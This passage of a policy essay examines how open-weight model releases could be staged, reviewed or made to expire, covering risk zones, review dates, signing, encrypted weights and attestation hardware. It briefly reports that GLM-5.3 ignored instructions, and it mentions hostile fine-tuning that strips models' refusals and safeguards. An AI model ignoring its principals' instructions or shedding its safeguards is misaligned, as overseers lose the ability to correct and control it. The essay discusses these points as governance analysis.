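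- **Yellow:** the risk is tolerable only with extra measures by the developer and the hosting platforms. The developer releases the model in stages, or gives access only to vetted researchers or through a hosted service.
- **Red:** the model has crossed a "red line", such as a specified level of danger in biology or cyberattacks, and the developer suspends or postpones release until it has evaluated the model again.

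Staged release is awkward for a model in the yellow zone, where monitoring and restricted access make the danger tolerable. Both end when the developer publishes the weights. That last stage therefore makes sense only if new evidence has moved the model into the green zone, or if defenders have used the earlier stages to reduce the danger. Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as an example of choosing a release channel but do not say which zone it was in.

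A model can also turn red after publication, for instance if someone discovers a new way to use it. In that case, "mitigation must shift to ecosystem-level responses, as open-weight release cannot be reversed." The framework's measures for this stage include watching derivatives on public sites, sharing early warnings, and having hosts check who their customers are. Defenders can use published models too. Axios reported that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach of its own systems after safeguards kept US models from helping.

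A red label thus gives other people more reason to act than an expired certificate would, because it means somebody has found a danger.

### Lower thresholds for published weights

Tse and colleagues want open-weight models to count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than hosted ones. The framework gives no numbers, so suppose, for illustration, that a developer may host models that score up to 60 on a hacking test but may publish the weights only of those that score up to 45. The developer could then host a model that scores 50 but could not publish its weights.

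The gap accounts for the control a developer loses by publishing a model's weights. A skilled team can also strip out the safeguards and pass the modified model to people who could not have removed them themselves. The framework calls for developers to measure what a model could do after hostile fine-tuning. An assessor who both uses that higher score and lowers the threshold could count the loss of safeguards twice, so the rules need to specify which score the threshold applies to.

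Whether a model is above the threshold also depends on a society's defences, so the same model could be above it in a country with weak computer security and below it in one with strong security. This is reasonable for a hosted service, which can launch in one country at a time, but published weights reach every country at once. A developer publishing weights would have to decide whose defences count, which the framework does not specify.

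The framework leaves out the risk of people losing control of an AI system, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases that risk. Irregular's finding that GLM-5.3 ignored instructions makes this exclusion look doubtful, since Z.AI can correct only the version it hosts.

### New tests after changes, and reviews by date

Under the framework, developers should repeat the affected tests after any material change in a model's training data, later training, architecture, tools or release mode. Including release mode is especially useful because moving a model from a hosted service to public download would require new tests even if its weights had not changed.

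These triggers work only if the person making the change knows about the rule and follows it. Someone who fine-tunes the model at home will probably do neither, and someone else may release a better tool for guiding AI agents without considering GLM-5.3. A review date would apply regardless, like the end date on a helmet's certificate.

Tse and colleagues recommend one periodic review of the threshold for future releases, in which developers check whether many small increases in capability have added up to a larger danger. The framework doesn't say how often to do this, but the interval should probably be short. Between June and August 2026, the best ExploitBench score among GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 rose from 24% to 32% and then to 54%.

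### A finding in September

Suppose a regulator approves a model for publication and sets its first review for 12 January 2028. The developer uploads the weights on 12 January 2027. On 6 September 2027, a university team finds that a new program for guiding AI agents lets the model break into a widely used hospital database, which it could not do in pre-release tests.

The finding should start a review immediately. The regulator first tells the database's maker, which has a fix ready on 27 September. That day, the regulator marks the model's cybersecurity results as out of date in a public register and warns hosts, hospitals and businesses known to use the model. Hugging Face can put the warning on the model's page, and hospitals can install the fix. The biology results remain current because the finding does not affect them.

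For three weeks, people who consult the register see results that the regulator knows are wrong. This is a drawback, but an announcement on 6 September would have shown attackers where to look before hospitals could protect themselves.

The developer had planned to publish a successor on 15 November. It now has to test that model with the new program, and the regulator can refuse permission to publish if the attack still works. Nobody can block the first model this way, because anyone who downloaded it in January can keep using it, including against hospitals that have not installed the fix.

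The review date played no part in this, because the researchers found the problem first. The date matters when nobody is looking for problems, because the register would mark all the old results as out of date on 12 January 2028 unless someone had repeated the tests, even if the developer had gone out of business. A hospital choosing a model would then know that the evidence was old.

A year is probably too long to wait for the first review. The four outside assessments of GLM-5.3 appeared within nine weeks of its publication, so a review after three months could have used all of them. Under a five-year certificate, the first scheduled reassessment would have come in 2031.

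### Stages that need not end in publication

*A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published in July 2026 by the US start-up Thinking Machines Lab, sets out a more cautious version of staged release. Access widens only when the evidence supports it, and the stages do not automatically end with the release of the weights. Z.AI promised a publication date at launch, which a developer following this approach could not do.

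One of the company's stages is hosted fine-tuning, in which customers train the model on their own data while the weights stay on the provider's servers. This allows more misuse than ordinary hosted access because customers can change the model's behaviour, but the provider can still monitor them and cut them off. Z.AI and Concordia's framework also includes another intermediate option, downloads for approved users only. A permission's expiry would affect these two options very differently, even though they look similarly cautious.

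| Stage | Who has the weights | What expiry could end |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored access over the internet | The developer | All use |
| Hosted fine-tuning | The developer | All use, including of customers' own versions |
| Download for approved users | The developer and known users | Lawful use, if the users agreed to delete the file |
| Public download | Anyone | The official download |

The developer loses technical control at the third stage, before the public can download anything. A university may delete its copy if a contract requires it, but one leak would have the same effect as publication.

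A review date works much better for a decision to withhold weights than for a decision to release them. Thinking Machines points out that a model held back today may become less risky as defences improve. The developer still has the only copy, so it can test the model again in a year and publish it then.

Thinking Machines tested its open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, before releasing them. Four outside organisations examined Inkling, and the company fine-tuned both models to comply with harmful requests. It concluded that the models added no material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. The fine-tuning was narrower than OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss, since Thinking Machines describes removing refusals but not training the models to be better at biology or hacking.

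The company calls its approach a high-level framework and has not yet published the conditions that would stop a release. For now, an outsider could not use the framework to show that Thinking Machines should have kept a model private.

### Voluntary rules and faster competitors

Z.AI's framework has the same weakness, because it recommends that developers make a holistic judgement about thresholds for their own products, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. Neither company faces a penalty for ignoring its own framework. A Concordia AI researcher praised the GLM-5.3 delay as the first that a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified on safety grounds. That is a real change in practice, but Concordia later wrote the framework with Z.AI, so its praise is not an independent audit.

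Competition makes voluntary delays harder to maintain. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) argues that if the United States gave up on open weights, Chinese models would spread anyway, possibly with weaker safeguards. He wants the US government to fund safer American models. Developers can also lose a lead quickly. GLM-5.2 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model in June, but NIST found that Kimi K3 outperformed it soon afterwards.

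This objection was weak for GLM-5.3. Kimi K3 was well behind it on ExploitBench, and US and UK government testers had found in July that Kimi K3 could not run code of its own choosing on the target in any of 41 tasks. The strongest closed models, with their safeguards off, did so in 20 tasks on average. Attackers therefore had no obvious open-weight substitute in August, and a delay of several months might have given defenders useful time. Z.AI chose two weeks, which carried little commercial risk. A longer wait would have carried more, because Z.AI's rules did not bind the makers of Kimi K3.

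## Attempts to make the weights file itself expire

Expiry could retire even a stranger's copy of a model if the weights file itself stopped working on a set date. An ordinary weights file can't do that because it holds only numbers and a description of how they fit together, with no program to check the date. As Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *CryptoTensors*, Hugging Face left programs out of its popular Safetensors format because an older format let a downloaded model run hidden code on the user's computer.

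Any time limit has to come from the software or hardware that runs the model. Developers can sign, encrypt or watermark a model, but only encryption can stop the file from working.

### Signing a model

A digital signature lets users check who published a model and whether anyone has changed it since. In June 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, introduced a standard format for signing models, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) describe in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. Signing takes four steps:

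1. The developer's software calculates a hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.
2. It puts all the hashes in a list.
3. It signs the list with a private key, a secret number that only the developer has.
4. It saves the signature in a separate file, which the developer publishes alongside the model.

A user's software then recalculates the hashes, compares them with the list, and checks the signature with the developer's public key. The software company Red Hat demonstrates this with IBM's open-weight Granite 3.2 in *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025). After someone deletes one of the signed files, the check fails with a "signature mismatch" error. But the error is only a warning, and software that never runs the check will not detect a change.

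The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), another industry group, reports in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) that since March 2025 Nvidia has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue. IBM also signs Granite models, but users have to install a tool and check the signatures themselves. Google has tried a more convenient approach on Kaggle, its site for sharing models and data. In an experiment described in OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025), Kaggle signed models during upload, checked the signatures and displayed the result.

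### Why a signature outlasts its certificate

A key does not reveal who owns it, so the developer also gets a signing certificate, which links the key to an identity such as a company email address. Unlike a certificate of conformity, a signing certificate does not mean that anyone has tested the model. The *Threat Model* of Sigstore, a signing service that works with the OpenSSF format, says that a valid signature shows who signed the software, not whether the software is "good".

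Signing certificates expire too, and those from Sigstore last only ten minutes. Suppose a developer gets one at 10:00 on 1 March 2027 and signs a model at 10:02, and a separate service records the time of signing. When a hospital checks the signature in 2031, its software still accepts it because the certificate was valid when the model was signed.

Sigstore's *Timestamps* explains that without a trusted record of the time, certificates would have to last months or years, and developers would have to keep re-signing the same files. Short-lived certificates reduce the damage if somebody later steals the key. Sigstore's *Spec* lists as an advantage that a file's lifetime no longer depends on its certificate's. The expiry of a signing certificate therefore doesn't affect how long people can use a model.

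### Revoking a signature

Suppose the developer finds a serious flaw in 2029 and announces that nobody should trust the signed model any more. The announcement doesn't change existing copies. Whoever runs the checking software decides which signers to trust and how to find out about revocations. A small organisation might keep a blocklist of revoked files. If a hospital's software checks that list, it can block the model from loading, but someone at home whose software doesn't check can keep using it.

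Even careful users can fail to notice that a model has been revoked if they have a modified copy, because its hash differs from the original's. CoSAI recommends that anyone who modifies a model sign the new version, but a revocation of the original would apply to that version only if someone had recorded that it was derived from the original.

Compressed copies are a common example. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most-downloaded collections of compressed models on Hugging Face. None recorded enough detail for an outsider to recreate the files exactly and so confirm their origin. This looks fixable. In a trial on four of the collections, Liu and Tsai supplied two missing details about the software settings and the compression recipe, and exactly reproduced seven of eight files. If uploaders published these details, a host could confirm which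 compressed copies came from a revoked model.

Signatures could also give a conformity certificate a machine-readable end date. CoSAI's proposal allows signed statements about a model's properties, such as its score on a test. A regulator could sign a statement that a particular file had passed assessment and that the result was valid until 1 June 2030. After that date, a hospital's software could refuse to load the file. This would save the hospital from checking a register by hand, but it would work only if the hospital chose to enforce the date.

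### Encrypted weights

Encryption is a stronger control because nobody can use the file without a key. Zhu and colleagues built an encrypted version of Safetensors that developers could post publicly for download. Their software encrypts each block of weights with its own key, then encrypts those keys with a master key. The file also contains signed rules about who may use the model and under what conditions.

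When someone tries to load the model, their software checks the rules that apply to their computer and requests access from a key broker, a server that holds the master key. The developer could run the broker or pay another company to run it. If the rules included an end date of 31 December 2030, the broker would refuse requests from 1 January 2031 onward, and anyone who had downloaded the file but never obtained the key could not use it.

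The system protects the weights from people without the key, but because it relies on software alone, it cannot guarantee that an authorised user's decrypted copy will stop working. The team has shown that the format works with two popular programs for running models, but describes its software as a proof of concept. The system is meant for private models, such as one a company has trained on medical records, rather than for open-weight releases.

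### Hardware that can switch a model off

The developer can end existing use only if the weights stay inside hardware that keeps checking for permission. Google already sells something like this. Customers can run a Gemini model on their own premises, on a Dell server with eight Nvidia H200 processors that matches Google's exact specification, and a Google technician installs the software. Google Cloud lists one supported model for this release, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

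According to Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation*, Gemini runs inside confidential virtual machines, sealed-off environments that protect both the weights and users' prompts. The server regularly proves to Google over the internet that it is still running the approved software, a process called remote attestation. If the server loses its connection for more than 30 consecutive minutes, the virtual machines shut down until the connection is restored.

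Google uses this mechanism to protect its model, but a company could also use it to enforce an expiry date. The company would stop approving the server on the day the certificate lapsed, and the model would stop soon afterwards, even though the file was still in the customer's building. Google's system is good evidence that expiry can work outside a developer's own data centre, at least on expensive servers that the developer has approved. The cloud company Cirrascale also offers Gemini on systems with no outside connection, where this method would not work because the systems could not regularly contact Google.

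Other methods are further from practical use. In *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (2024), Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues tie a model to features of a particular machine, such as how many processor cycles it takes to do a calculation. They aim to make unauthorised use inconvenient. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) describes models that give almost random answers without a key made from some of their own weights. Neither lock needs an end date, so a separate system would have to withdraw access.

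Homomorphic encryption would give the developer more control, because it lets a computer run a model without decrypting the weights. The developer would have to encrypt each user's input and could stop doing so at any time. But Casper and colleagues report that existing systems can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has more than a thousand times as many.

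A developer could also publish most of a model and keep the rest on its own server. Switching off the server would disable every copy that depended on it. A language model would have to contact the server for each new fragment of text, which would slow it down. Researchers also don't yet know how well this protects the missing part of a large model.

### Why these models are no longer open

Casper and colleagues point out that models released in these ways are not open-weight in the usual sense, because users cannot run the whole model independently. Anyone might be able to download an encrypted file from Hugging Face, but they would still need permission to use it. For the purposes of expiry, such a model is closer to a hosted model that runs on the customer's computer.

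A developer therefore has to encrypt the weights before publishing them. If Microsoft had encrypted WizardLM-2 after deleting it, the new file would have been secure, but existing copies would still have worked.

Gomes wants to avoid this choice by putting controls in the chips that run AI models. Weights could then circulate widely, while the hardware recorded how people used them or limited the computing power available for unapproved work. In principle, such chips could also block any model whose certificate had expired. Gomes acknowledges difficulties including older chips without the controls, the number of machines to check and the threat to civil liberties. He suggests an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. That much supervision might be reasonable for a few extremely dangerous models, but it is a lot to require just to retire ordinary ones.

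### Watermarks and fingerprints

Developers can hide identifying marks, called watermarks, in a model or its output. Some watermarks appear only in the output and depend on software that users can turn off. Others are in the weights, for instance as a faint pattern across the numbers or as a change that makes the model respond unusually to a particular input.

A fingerprint identifies a model from features it already has. Casper and colleagues describe methods that reconstruct a family tree of models by comparing their weights. This could help a host find derivatives of a model with an expired certificate when their model cards don't name a parent. AISI compares these tools to fingerprinting in criminal investigations, which is useful even though some people can avoid it. It thinks the main obstacle is getting download sites to adopt the tools.

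Neither watermarks nor fingerprints can disable a model. Zhu and colleagues call watermarking "passive" because it may reveal unauthorised use but cannot prevent it. A hosting site that recognises a derivative can remove it, but a person running the same file at home will notice no difference.

### "Self-destructing models"

The term "self-destructing models", from a 2023 paper by Henderson and colleagues, refers to models that resist harmful retraining, not models that stop working after a set time. The aim is to make a model hard to adapt to harmful tasks while leaving it useful for others. Casper and colleagues list the paper's method among those that expose a model to tampering during training so that the finished model resists it. Such resistance has generally not lasted long against determined attackers. Even if it did, someone who never tried to retrain the model could use it indefinitely.

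### What time-limited access would cost

A working time limit would be valuable if a model turned out to be dangerous. In the earlier example, where someone discovers a flaw after a year, publishing the weights led to $40 million of expected harm. If every copy ran on hardware that shut down within 30 minutes of the discovery, the expected harm would be about $570. Customers could also keep their data on their own premises, which they cannot do with an ordinary hosted model.

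Time limits seem most useful for testing before release. For example, Z.AI could have given outside researchers protected copies of GLM-5.3 for three months and decided whether to release the model after seeing their results. The hardware would end the researchers' access even if they forgot to delete their copies. To test the model as an attacker would, they would still need permission to fine-tune it inside the protected environment.

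The drawbacks are much greater for models already in general use. Tse and colleagues note that some research into how models work requires direct access to the weights, which sealed hardware would prevent unless the developer made an exception. Published weights also let researchers check one another's results. If a model's keys expired in 2030, nobody could then repeat a 2028 experiment on it or investigate a problem discovered in 2032.

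Expiry can also conflict with privacy and offline use. Google's system keeps the model on the customer's premises but requires a constant internet connection. The offline app for cassava farmers could not work with that requirement. Checking less often would allow longer offline use, but it would also delay any shutdown.

Users would also depend on the company that controlled the keys. It could raise its prices, go bankrupt, or receive a government order like the one that made Anthropic switch off Fable 5. If its key server closed, safe models could stop working along with dangerous ones. Gomes makes a similar point about hosted AI, which leaves countries dependent on foreign providers even when it is cheap. An independent organisation could hold the keys instead and promise to keep them available if the developer failed, but users would then depend on that organisation, and a government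 could order it to withhold the keys.

These drawbacks may be acceptable for a model that is too dangerous to publish but useful enough to run outside the developer's data centre. They are not acceptable for most open-weight models, because people choose such models largely so they can keep using them without anyone's permission.
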